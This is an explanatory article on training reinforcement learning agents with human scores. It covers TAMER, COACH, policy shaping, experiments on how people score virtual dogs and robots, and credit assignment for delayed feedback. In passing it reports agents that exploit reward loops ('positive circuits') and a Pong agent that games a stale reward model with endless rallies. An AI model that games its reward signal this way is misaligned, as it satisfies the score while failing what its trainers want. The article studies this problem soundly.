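# Shaping an agent's reward with human scores for steps and segments

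## Human scores, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number, called the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces the reward, such as points in a video game or a penalty for every second a robot takes to finish. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write such a rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. People can recognise a clean table, but they struggle to express it as a function of a robot's sensor readings, and a rough attempt often rewards behaviour that nobody wanted.

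A person can instead watch the agent act, or read its written reasoning, and give a human score, which is a number for how good a piece of behaviour was. The piece may be a step (one action, or one line of a written solution), a segment (several consecutive steps judged together) or a trajectory (everything the agent does from the start to the end of an attempt). W. Bradley Knox calls this way of teaching interactive shaping in his doctoral thesis, *Learning from human-generated reward* (2012). The word "shaping" comes from animal training, where B. F. Skinner used it for reinforcing closer and closer approximations to a target behaviour. Knox and Stone point out in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) that reinforcement learning researchers often use the word more narrowly, for adding a signal to a reward that the environment already provides.

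The scorer doesn't need to know how to program or how to do the task herself. But the agent tries to maximise her scores, which reflect only part of what she wants. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, therefore separate the learning objective, the quantity the agent maximises, from the task objective, what the scorer wants done, since an agent can do very well on the first and still fail the second.

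### States, actions and a corridor

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) writes as a tuple $(S, A, P, r, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states the agent can be in, and $A$ is the set of actions it can take. $P$ gives the probability of each next state after an action, $r(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The agent chooses actions using a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

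The Markov assumption is that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Human scores don't always fit this assumption. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues trained a chat-room agent on scores from the room's users. One user seemed to dislike a certain word game mainly when it had just been played, so his score depended on recent history. Cobot could learn this pattern only because its designers had included that history in the state.

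The following example illustrates the remaining terms. Four cells stand in a row, numbered 1 to 4. The agent starts in cell 1, and the attempt ends when it reaches the goal in cell 4. The state is the agent's cell, and the actions are left and right. If the agent moves left from cell 1, it hits a wall and stays in place. A trainer gives +1 for every step towards the goal and −0.5 for every step away, counting a bump into the wall as a step away. There is no separate reward for reaching the goal. Most people would find this a natural way to teach. The example is simpler than real training because the trainer scores every step immediately and never changes her standard.

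### Return, value and advantage

The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Only the immediate reward counts at $\gamma = 0$, while a reward far in the future counts as much as one now at $\gamma = 1$. An agent that walks straight down the corridor has a return of $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2$, which is 1 at $\gamma = 0$, 1.75 at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 3 at $\gamma = 1$.

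How far ahead an agent looks depends on both the discount factor and the length of a step. Knox and Stone mention an experiment with a high discount factor, $\gamma = 0.99$, but each step lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead kept only about 13% of its weight.

Three further quantities compare situations and choices. *RLinf-VLA* (2025) gives their standard definitions, in which $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for the average over many attempts by an agent that follows policy $\pi$:

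$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$$

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a]$$

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

The state value $V$ is the return the agent can expect from a state if it follows its policy. The action value $Q$ is the return it can expect if it first takes a particular action and then follows the policy. The advantage $A$ is $Q - V$. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as the benefit of picking one action and then returning to the policy, relative to following the policy all along. A positive advantage means that the action has a higher expected return than following the policy from that state.

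For a corridor agent whose policy is always to go right, with $\gamma = 0.5$, the numbers come out as follows.

| Cell | State value | Action value of right | Action value of left | Advantage of left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.375 | −1.375 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.375 | −1.125 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.75 |

The entry for left in cell 2 is $-0.5 + 0.5 \times 1.75 = 0.375$, because the agent gets −0.5 at once and lands in cell 1, where it can expect 1.75. Turning back is a mistake in every cell, as it should be, but this result depends on $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, turning back in cell 3 has an advantage of +0.21, because the agent can then earn the same +1 again. Knox and Stone use the term "positive circuits" for repeatable loops whose total reward is positive.

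Agents rarely know these values and have to estimate them. Q-learning, a common method that several of the early experiments with human scores used, keeps a running estimate of $Q$ and corrects it after each step. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, give the rule, which amounts to a weighted average of the old estimate and a fresh one:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)\,\bigr]$$

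Here $s'$ is the state the agent reaches, and $b$ ranges over the actions available there. The bracket contains the new estimate, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the new estimate gets. If every estimate starts at zero and $\alpha = 0.3$, the trainer's first +1 for a step right from cell 1 raises that action's estimate to 0.3. A score in cell 3 affects the estimate for cell 1 only after further visits, because each update draws only on the neighbouring state.

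### From a chat room to mathematics

Cobot was an agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. Between May and October 2000 it took 63,123 actions on its own initiative, such as changing the topic or introducing two users to each other, and Isbell and colleagues logged 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 people. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2005) describes a simulated kitchen in which players taught an agent named Sophie to bake a cake by using a mouse to send scores between −1 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) reports that 17 of 18 players succeeded. In 2009 Knox and Stone introduced TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", which treats a trainer's score as a judgement of recent behaviour and learns to predict it. Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris.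 By the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average, while the other learning methods that Knox and Stone compared cleared five or fewer. Some of those methods reached hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues extended the approach to larger tasks, Atari games and simulated robots. They asked contractors to pick the better of two clips, each one to two seconds long, instead of scoring them, because they had found comparisons more consistent than absolute scores. The researchers themselves taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons in under an hour. From 2022, researchers at DeepMind, and then at OpenAI, applied step-by-step judgement to language models. They had people label individual lines of written solutions to mathematics problems, and used the labels to train process reward models, which rate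 each step of a solution.

### Three uses of a human score

Isbell and colleagues used the human score as Cobot's whole reward, so $r_t = h_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward and $h_t$ the human score at time $t$. Users could give a "reward" or "punish" command at any moment, and Cobot also counted everyday gestures such as a hug or a spank, at a lower weight. It learned which remarks were welcome only from these signals. Because some 250 users with differing tastes gave scores, Isbell and colleagues learned separate values for each user and blended the policies of those in the room, so that a few enthusiastic users could not determine how Cobot behaved towards everyone else.

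Sophie's kitchen added the human score to a coded reward: $r_t = r^{\text{coded}}_t + h_t$. Thomaz and Breazeal set the coded reward to −0.04 in every state short of the goal, to encourage quick solutions, and to −1 for disasters such as putting the eggs in the oven. The relative size of the two signals has large effects. One full positive score from a player cancelled 25 steps of the time penalty. Knox and Stone objected to this kind of sum, arguing that the two signals contain different information and should be treated differently. Combining them can still help, however. Knox tested several methods in *Learning from human-generated reward*, and two of them consistently did better with both signals than with either alone.

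TAMER uses supervised learning to fit a score model, a function $\hat{h}(s,a)$ that predicts the score a person would give. The inputs are states and actions, and the labels are the human scores. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted score.

Human scores can train a model that then supplies the agent's reward. In their 2014 experiments, Knox and Stone trained a model on key presses worth +1 or −1 and used its predictions as the only reward for a reinforcement learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues did the same with comparisons between clips, fitting a model that assigns a reward to each step so that the clips people are more likely to choose have higher totals.

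The main reason to train a reward model is to reduce the human time needed. Cobot received roughly one scored event for every twenty actions over five months, in a community whose members had time to spare. Christiano and colleagues used algorithms that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and they considered direct scoring impractical at that scale. Their contractors took three to five seconds per comparison and worked between half an hour and five hours on a task. The model supplied the remaining rewards, so people judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

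### A live scorer and a model of the scorer

A person scoring an agent live can change how they score in response to its behaviour. In the kitchen study, players gave more scores per action as training went on, and many explained that they had come to see their feedback working. Cobot's two most dedicated trainers instead scored less often once it behaved as they liked, so its average reward fell while it was learning their preferences correctly. A scorer may also notice that the agent has found a behaviour that earns praise without advancing the task, and start giving that behaviour lower scores.

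Human trainers take time to respond, and they eventually stop scoring. Knox and Stone assume that nobody responds to an event in under 0.2 seconds, and most of their Tetris trainers had stopped scoring by the end of the fifth game. A score model instantly returns a number for any state and action, including combinations that no person has seen, and it continues to do so after the trainer has left.

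That speed is also dangerous, because a score model is reliable only near the examples it learned from, and some of its predictions elsewhere will be too high. The agent searches for behaviour with a high score and cannot tell a deserved high score from a mistaken one. In Knox and Stone's 2014 grid-world experiments, the grid had 30 states and four actions, and the algorithm recalculated the value of every state about 40 times between actions. It therefore used predicted scores about 4,800 times in 0.8 seconds, while a trainer could press a key a few times at most.

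In one test with the video game Pong, Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the beginning of training and then left the score model unchanged. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The comparisons came from a program that used the game's true score, so the labels were correct. But the score model had learned only from the agent's early play, and its predictions captured only part of the true reward once the agent played differently.

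To fix this, they kept collecting comparisons while the agent learned, so that people could judge its newest behaviour. They also trained three models instead of one and asked people about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most, to focus their limited attention where a prediction was probably wrong. Choosing clips this way helped less than one might expect, and it made performance worse in some tasks. Models trained on much the same comparisons can make the same error, and selecting clips by disagreement will miss it.

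## What a trainer's number measures

Suppose the trainer in the corridor presses +1 as the agent steps right from cell 2. The learning algorithm needs a rule for using that number, and any such rule assumes something about what she meant. Researchers have built methods on five different assumptions.

| Reading of the score | What +1 for a step means | What the agent does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The step earned one unit, which counts together with later scores | Picks the action with the highest expected return |
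| Action value | The step was good, with its later consequences already taken into account | Learns to predict scores and picks the action with the highest prediction |
| Advantage | The step was better than what the agent usually does here | Makes the action more likely, in proportion to the score |
| Evidence | The trainer thinks this action is right, and she may be mistaken | Raises its estimate of the probability that the action is right |
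| Message | The trainer wants the agent to learn a policy that includes this action | Works out which policy she probably has in mind |

For an isolated choice, such as whether to press a lever, all five lead to the same behaviour, because the agent comes to prefer the action with the better scores. They lead to different behaviour when an action changes which scores the agent can get later, or when the trainer changes her scoring as the agent improves.

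### A reward or an action value

An agent that treats scores as rewards tries to maximise their sum, so its trainer has to consider how her scores add up. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues point out in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that if the agent creates a problem and then fixes it, her punishment for creating the problem must outweigh all the praise she will give for the repair. Otherwise the agent gains by creating problems. The corridor trainer did not calculate this, which is why the agent gained by turning back in cell 3 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

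Knox and Stone designed TAMER around the idea that the trainer can look ahead for the agent. She watches a step, considers where it will lead, and gives a score that already accounts for the consequences. The score then serves as a label for the step, so the agent can choose steps by predicted score alone, without adding later scores. In the corridor, the model learns to predict +1 for right and −0.5 for left in every cell, so the agent walks to the goal whatever the discount factor.

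When the trainer gives a score, the program subtracts the predicted score from it and adjusts the model by a fraction of the difference. When she gives no score, the program changes nothing, since she may have looked away or stopped training. The predictions don't need to match her scores exactly, because the agent will make the same choices if the model ranks the actions in each state as she would. The trainer can also make the agent explore by punishing an unwanted action until its predicted score falls below that of another action, which the agent then tries. Knox and Stone add that an agent needs another way to explore if the trainer doesn't know about some good actions.

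Mountain Car, a standard test problem, shows why the trainer has to look ahead. A car between two steep hills must reach the top of one, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up. It has to back away from the goal to build up speed, so a trainer who scored only progress towards the goal would punish a necessary move. Nineteen people trained TAMER agents on this problem.

On average, their TAMER agents reached the goal faster than a conventional reinforcement learning agent tuned for quick learning. A second conventional agent, tuned for performance over 20 attempts, caught up after about five attempts. The five weakest trainers' agents did somewhat worse than that second agent, so the method's results depend a good deal on who is scoring.

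As early as 2009, Knox and Stone suspected that as an agent improves, trainers expect more of it for the same score. They had not tested this, but they chose learning methods that could follow a slowly changing target.

### The same step under three histories

In an experiment reported in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), people recruited online trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green squares. After each step, the person moved a slider that ran from −50 to 50. Its labels included treats, praise, scolding and a mild electric shock, and the midpoint meant "do nothing".

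Each person learned beforehand that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The dog behaved according to its label for two attempts. In the third, every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the scores for the first step.

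| Behaviour in the first two attempts | Mean score for the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step when it improved on what the dog had done before and to punish it otherwise. Scores varied widely within each group, with standard deviations between 20 and 25, and only the "bad" group differed reliably from the other two. But the average score changed sign while the state and action stayed the same. TAMER tries to learn a fixed function of state and action, which can't reproduce that pattern.

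MacGlashan and colleagues proposed the advantage as a better model. Suppose a state has three actions with values 1, 2 and 3, and the agent already behaves well everywhere else, so these values stay fixed. If the agent almost always picks the worst action, the state's value is about 1, and the middle action's advantage is $2 - 1 = +1$. Once it learns to pick the best action, the state's value is about 3, and the middle action's advantage is $2 - 3 = -1$.

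| Agent's usual action | State value | Advantage of action worth 1 | Advantage of action worth 2 | Advantage of action worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Worth 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Worth 3 | 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The last column also accounts for the finding in several earlier studies that trainers give less praise as training goes on. The advantage of the best action shrinks from +2 to 0 as the agent adopts it. Tiredness would also make people score less often, so MacGlashan and colleagues wanted an experiment in which the sign of the score changed and not just its frequency.

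### COACH

Their algorithm, COACH (short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"), puts the score straight into a policy gradient, a method that adjusts the policy in the direction that increases the expected return. Ordinary actor-critic algorithms have two parts. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much better or worse each step went than expected. COACH uses the human score $h$ in place of the critic's estimate:

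$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, h\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the policy, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\nabla_\theta\, \pi(a \mid s)$ is the direction of change in $\theta$ that makes the action more likely. A positive score moves the policy in that direction, and a negative score moves it the opposite way. The division corrects for the agent collecting more scores for the actions it takes more often.

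For example, suppose a single number $\theta$ sets the agent's probability of going right rather than left to $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and $\alpha = 0.5$. If the agent goes right half the time, one score of +1 for going right raises that probability to about 56%. If it goes right 90% of the time, the same score raises the probability only to about 90.4%.

MacGlashan and colleagues show that the average update follows the gradient of the return if the scores equal the advantage on average. The policy then climbs to a local optimum, where no small change would improve it. Scores equal to the action value also work, as do scores that differ from it by the same amount for every action in a state. A trainer can therefore be more generous in some states than in others without doing harm on average, provided she is equally generous to all the actions within a state.

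Strictly, a trainer would have to see inside the agent to know its advantages. In practice she estimates its policy by watching it.

### The robot that stopped staying

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer, one of the co-authors, gave scores of +1, +4 or −1 with a game controller. COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but tended to forget earlier lessons while learning new ones, and it failed on the two behaviours that the trainer built up from parts.

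They then designed a test to isolate the forgetting. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball, and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. The trainer taught it to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession, which TAMER added up into a large score. The trainer then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed, but after the trainer rewarded it once for staying, it drove forward.

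For example, suppose the model had learned to predict 5 for staying and 3 for driving forward. A single +1 for staying counts as an example of what staying is worth, so the prediction falls from 5 towards 1. Once it drops below 3, the robot drives off, even though the trainer meant the +1 as mild approval of something the robot already knew. Under COACH, by contrast, any positive score for staying makes staying more likely.

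This case shows that the failure can happen and why, but not how often ordinary trainers would cause it. The trainer knew both algorithms and deliberately tapered praise, a technique that suits COACH. One of the more complex tasks also required a final reward to reinforce a long run of earlier actions, which only COACH's settings allowed, so TAMER's failure on that task is weak evidence about how to interpret the trainer's number.

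### Good and bad marks as evidence

Policy shaping, which Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013, discards the size of the score and keeps only its sign. Each mark is evidence about whether an action is right, from a trainer who is sometimes wrong. Let $C$ be the probability that any one mark is correct, and let $\Delta$ be the number of good marks minus the number of bad marks for an action in a given state. The probability that the action is right is

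$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

The formula applies Bayes' rule, starting from even odds that the action is right. Each mark on a right action is good with probability $C$ and bad with probability $1-C$, and for a wrong action these probabilities are swapped. A good mark and a bad mark cancel out, so the result depends only on the difference between the number of good marks and the number of bad marks.

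With $C = 0.9$ and $\Delta = 2$, the probability is $0.81/(0.81+0.01)$, or about 0.99. With $C = 0.7$, two net good marks give only 0.84, and five are needed to reach about 0.99. If $C = 0.5$, the marks are no better than coin flips, and the probability stays at 0.5 however many there are. In the full algorithm, the agent multiplies this probability by the one it has learned from the task's own reward.

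The calculation treats each mark as independent, which Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge is only an approximation. A trainer who misjudges an action once will probably misjudge it again. Ten good marks from a trainer with $C = 0.7$ give a probability above 0.999, even if all ten come from the same misunderstanding.

Cederborg and colleagues tested the method with 26 volunteers, who watched recorded games of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. They compared these marks with those of a simulated teacher based on one policy that always won. They measured the agent's average game score over 1,000 games of learning, with $C$ set to 0.7.

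| Source of the marks | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| Volunteers, open instructions | 462 | 413 |
| Volunteers told that silence would mean "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| Volunteers told that silence would mean "could be better" | 459 | 410 |

The volunteers did better than the simulated teacher, contrary to the researchers' expectation. The simulated teacher gave a bad mark to any action that differed from its own winning policy, even if that action would also have won. People seem to have accepted more than one good way to play. So a trainer who marks an action as right may not mean that it is the one they would have chosen, and an algorithm that assumes a single correct action can misinterpret an accurate trainer.

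Instructions also changed the marks. The volunteers gave no mark for about 30% of the actions. Half of them were later told that Pac-Man would interpret silence as no mistake, and their marks then helped the agent less than marks given under the open instructions. The games were the same, but mirrored so that the volunteers wouldn't recognise them.

### Scores as messages

In 2019, Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked whether people intend their scores as incentives or as signals. A learner that treats them as signals considers every policy the trainer might want to teach and asks how well each one would explain her scores:

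$$P(\pi^* \mid \text{scores}) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(h_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is a candidate target policy, and $P(\pi^*)$ is its probability before any scores arrive. Each factor in the product is the probability that a trainer with that target would give score $h_i$ to action $a_i$ in state $s_i$. The learner then picks the action that the most likely policies select.

If the learner considers all policies equally plausible at first and expects only praise for correct actions and punishment for incorrect ones, the result is close to policy shaping. The two methods differ in what the learner can assume about the trainer. Suppose the corridor agent first assumes that she wants it to go either right everywhere or left everywhere. If she praises a step right from cell 2, the agent can infer that it should also go right from cells 1 and 3. MacGlashan and colleagues describe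 an algorithm called SABL that also learns from the trainer's silence, which it interprets by estimating how often she gives explicit praise or punishment.

Ho and colleagues tested which kind of learner people have in mind by looking for positive circuits in the scores people gave. A positive circuit is a loop of steps whose scores add up to more than zero. A learner that maximises reward will keep repeating the loop instead of finishing the task, so someone who expects such a learner should avoid creating these loops. The loops do no harm to a learner that interprets scores as signals.

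In the first experiment, 39 people helped train dogs to walk along a path to a house and stay out of a garden. The yard had nine tiles, and each trial showed a new dog taking one step, which people scored from −1 to 1. The 24 trials covered every possible step, so the researchers could add up each person's scores along any route. One six-step loop led most of the way along the path and then back through the garden to the start. Its scores added up to 1.20 on average.

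Ho and colleagues also asked participants what the dogs would prefer. For example, 35 of the 39 people thought that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all. Thirty-six of the 39 had created at least one positive circuit even when the researchers used such answers instead of the slider's numbers. The labels on the slider made little difference. In a follow-up, 36 of 40 people created circuits with a scale of physical rewards and punishments, and 35 of 40 with a scale of praise and scolding.

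The scores of 15 people were consistent with signalling which actions were right, but another 16 people scored the place where the dog ended up. They praised it for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. Most of these 16 had correctly described the goal beforehand, so they had probably not misunderstood the task. Ho and colleagues suggest that they may have been teaching "stay on the path" as a first lesson. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report on the same experiment, found only one participant whose scores would have suited a reward-maximising learner.

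People who are punished seem to treat punishment in a similar way. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people interpret it as a signal and expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

### A learner that people find easy to teach

Circuits show that people don't design their scores for a far-sighted reward maximiser. People may instead be sending signals, or offering incentives to a learner they imagine cares only about the next reward. The questions about dogs' preferences don't settle which, because a dog could enjoy four praises after two scoldings without planning a route to get them.

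In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared the possibilities by testing which learners people could teach. They recruited 791 people to train simulated dogs on a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. The dog had 40 steps to learn to head for the door from every tile. Some dogs used Q-learning with different discount factors. Others were signal-reading learners, which kept the sum or the average of the scores for each action.

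| Learner | Dogs trained successfully |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, $\gamma = 0$ | 47–51% |
| Q-learning, $\gamma = 0.1$ | 47% |
| Q-learning, $\gamma = 0.45$ | 35–37% |
| Q-learning, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 22–25% |
| Signals, sum of scores | 30–33% |
| Signals, average of scores | 26–27% |

The ranges cover two versions of the task, one of which let people preview how a score would change the dog's preferences. An ideal teacher who knew exactly how each dog learned could have taught any of them in 11 steps on average, while people who succeeded took 21 to 25.

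The far-sighted learner did badly, as expected from Ho's results, but the signal-reading learners did worse than the short-sighted Q-learner. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because Q-learning at $\gamma = 0$ only predicts the next score and picks the action with the highest prediction, which is TAMER's principle. Chuang and colleagues point out that the averaging learner is also a form of Q-learning with $\gamma = 0$. However, the successful Q-learner gave 90% of the weight to the latest score, while the averaging learner weighted old and new scores equally.

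The task favoured learners with a short memory. Each dog started on the tile next to the door, so the trainer first had to drive it away from the door to reach the other tiles, and then teach it the opposite. A learner that holds on to its early lessons is hard to retrain. The experiment supports the claim that people find it easiest to teach a learner that responds strongly and predictably to their latest score. It provides little evidence about whether they think of that score as a signal or a treat.

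### How well the advantage fits

There is good evidence that people adjust their scores to the agent's current policy, but the virtual-dog experiment gives some reason to doubt that those scores equal the advantage. When the alright dog takes its usual detour, it does no better or worse than its policy, so the step's advantage should be about zero, yet people gave it −18.3. The good dog had got worse, so its advantage should have been the lowest, but its average score of −10.8 was slightly, though not reliably, higher. Perhaps people compared the dog with how well it ought to be doing by then.

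Ho and colleagues found a different mismatch when 41 people trained a single dog over several simulated days. The dog improved and then performed perfectly for seven days in a row. Praise for correct steps along the path declined steadily but was still about 0.43 (the maximum was 1) the next time the dog took those steps, even though the advantage of an action that the agent always takes is zero. By then the scores for the six-step loop had fallen to an average of 0.19, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

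People have some of the information that advantage scoring requires. In a shorter version of this experiment, their ratings of the dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability. Their ratings of its day-to-day improvement were less accurate. The 2019 paper gives a correlation of 0.44 for these, whereas the 2015 report gave 0.85.

There is also a mathematical objection to COACH. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, examined it under three idealised kinds of score:

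- **Reward feedback:** the immediate reward for the step.
- **Policy feedback:** 1 if the action matches the trainer's target policy, and 0 if it doesn't.
- **Advantage feedback:** the action's advantage under the agent's current policy.

Their abstract states that COACH can behave suboptimally under all three types of feedback, but they argue for this in detail only under reward and policy feedback. Under advantage feedback, they accept MacGlashan and colleagues' argument that COACH should converge.

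The problem arises because COACH leaves the discount factor $\gamma$ out of its updates. Shah and colleagues give an example with five states in which the agent starts in the middle. Going left earns a reward of 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 immediately. Left is worth $4 + 10\gamma$, so it is better only if $\gamma$ is above 0.6. COACH behaves as if $\gamma$ were 1, so it always goes left.

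Advantage scores avoid this error because they already include the discounted future. They also average to zero over the agent's own choices. For example, an agent that picks equally often among actions worth 1, 2 and 3 gets advantages of −1, 0 and +1. Therefore, if the algorithm also credits later scores to earlier steps, as COACH does in practice, those later scores cancel out on average. The remaining discrepancy is that COACH gives an update at step 10 as much weight as one at the start, while the discounted objective gives it less. This can matter when the same few parameters control several states, so that improving the agent's behavior in one state makes it worse in another.

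Shah and colleagues' variant, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a score at step 10 has about 35% of the weight of a score at the start. They prove that E-COACH converges under all three kinds of feedback, although in general only to a local optimum or a saddle point, where the gradient is also zero. The proof for policy feedback relies on an agent that follows the target policy collecting 1 at every step forever, which doesn't happen if the attempt ends at the goal. With scores of 1 and 0 in the corridor and $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent in cell 3 gets 1 for finishing, but $0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71$ for stepping back before finishing.

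Shah and colleagues also ran simulations on a 10-by-10 grid. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback, while TAMER failed with immediate rewards and had difficulty with advantages, though they mention that it had handled advantage feedback in other experiments. A program supplied all the scores, so they followed their formulas exactly. The 16 people who praised Ho's dogs for walking the wrong way along the path were not following the formula for policy feedback, and if E-COACH treated their scores as rewards, it could converge on a policy that makes the dog walk back and forth.

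## How a number gets attached to a step

Human trainers take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to respond to a step, according to MacGlashan and colleagues, and by then the agent may have moved on to another step. The learning program receives a number and a time, so it has to infer which step the trainer meant.

Matching a score to the right step is harder when the agent acts quickly. In Tetris, TAMER's agents placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could score each placement before the next. In Mountain Car, each step lasted about 150 milliseconds, so the car had taken at least one more step by the time a trainer reacted.

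### Dividing a press among recent steps

Knox and Stone handle the delay with a probability distribution $f$ over the time a trainer takes to respond. If a step began $a$ seconds before the press and ended $b$ seconds before it, the step's credit is

$$c = \int_{b}^{a} f(x)\,dx$$

A step's credit is the probability that the trainer was responding to that step, and the credits of all recent steps add up to 1. For this formula, Knox and Stone assume that each press is about a single step. They accept that this is sometimes wrong, but they expect little harm because neighbouring steps share the credit.

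In a later experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone used a grid world where each step lasted about 0.8 seconds. The program assumed that the trainer's delay was spread evenly between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds. If the trainer presses a key 0.3 seconds into a step, then under this assumption she is responding to something that happened 0.15 to 0.4 seconds earlier. The current step covers the most recent 0.15 seconds of that 0.25-second window, or 60%, and the previous step covers the other 40%.

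| Time of the press | Credit to the previous step | Credit to the current step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s into the step | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 s into the step | 80% | 20% |
| 0.3 s into the step | 40% | 60% |
| 0.4 s or later | 0% | 100% |

This version of TAMER divides the score itself between steps. A press of +1 at 0.3 seconds adds two labels to the training data, 0.6 for the current step and 0.4 for the previous one. If the score model kept a separate prediction for each step, starting from zero, the experiment's learning rate of 0.2 would raise the predictions to 0.12 and 0.08. When a trainer praises the agent for correcting a wrong turn, part of the praise may therefore go to the wrong turn.

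When an agent takes steps faster, each step receives a smaller share of the score. The TurtleBot took a step every 33 milliseconds, so a score delayed by 0.2 to 0.8 seconds applies to actions taken about 6 to 24 steps earlier. When MacGlashan and colleagues ran TAMER on the robot, they spread each score evenly over that window, so each step in it received about 5.5% of the score.

### A fixed delay and a fading trace

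COACH deals with the delay differently. On the TurtleBot, it matched each score to the action from six steps earlier, or 0.198 seconds. To cover slower reactions, it used an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions that fades with every step:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(a_{t-d} \mid s_{t-d})}{\pi(a_{t-d} \mid s_{t-d})}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha h e$$

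Here $d$ is the delay in steps, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the record fades. The fraction comes from the basic COACH rule. When a score $h$ arrives, the action from $d$ steps ago gets full weight, the action before it gets weight $\lambda$, the one before that $\lambda^2$, and so on.

MacGlashan and colleagues kept two traces, and the button the trainer pressed determined which one was used. The +1 and −1 buttons used $\lambda = 0.95$, at which the weight halves about every 13 steps, or a little under half a second. An action 0.8 seconds before the press still gets about 40% of the full weight. The +4 button used $\lambda = 0.9999$, at which the weight takes nearly four minutes to halve.

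Training a behaviour took less time than the period a +4 covered, so a single +4 could reinforce almost everything the robot had done in the session. The trainer pressed the +4 button after using a ball to lure the robot to a cylinder. This reinforced the whole approach at once, but it would also have reinforced any mistakes along the way.

A trace also affects the size of an update differently from TAMER's credits. The credits add up to 1, so a wider window leaves less credit for each step. The weights in a trace can add up to more than 1, and at $\lambda = 0.95$ they total about 20 once the agent has been acting for a few seconds.

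### Trainers who wait for the result

Reaction time is only part of the delay. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) had people train agents to play the Atari game Bowling. The trainers' scores typically arrived two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered, probably because they waited to see how many pins fell.

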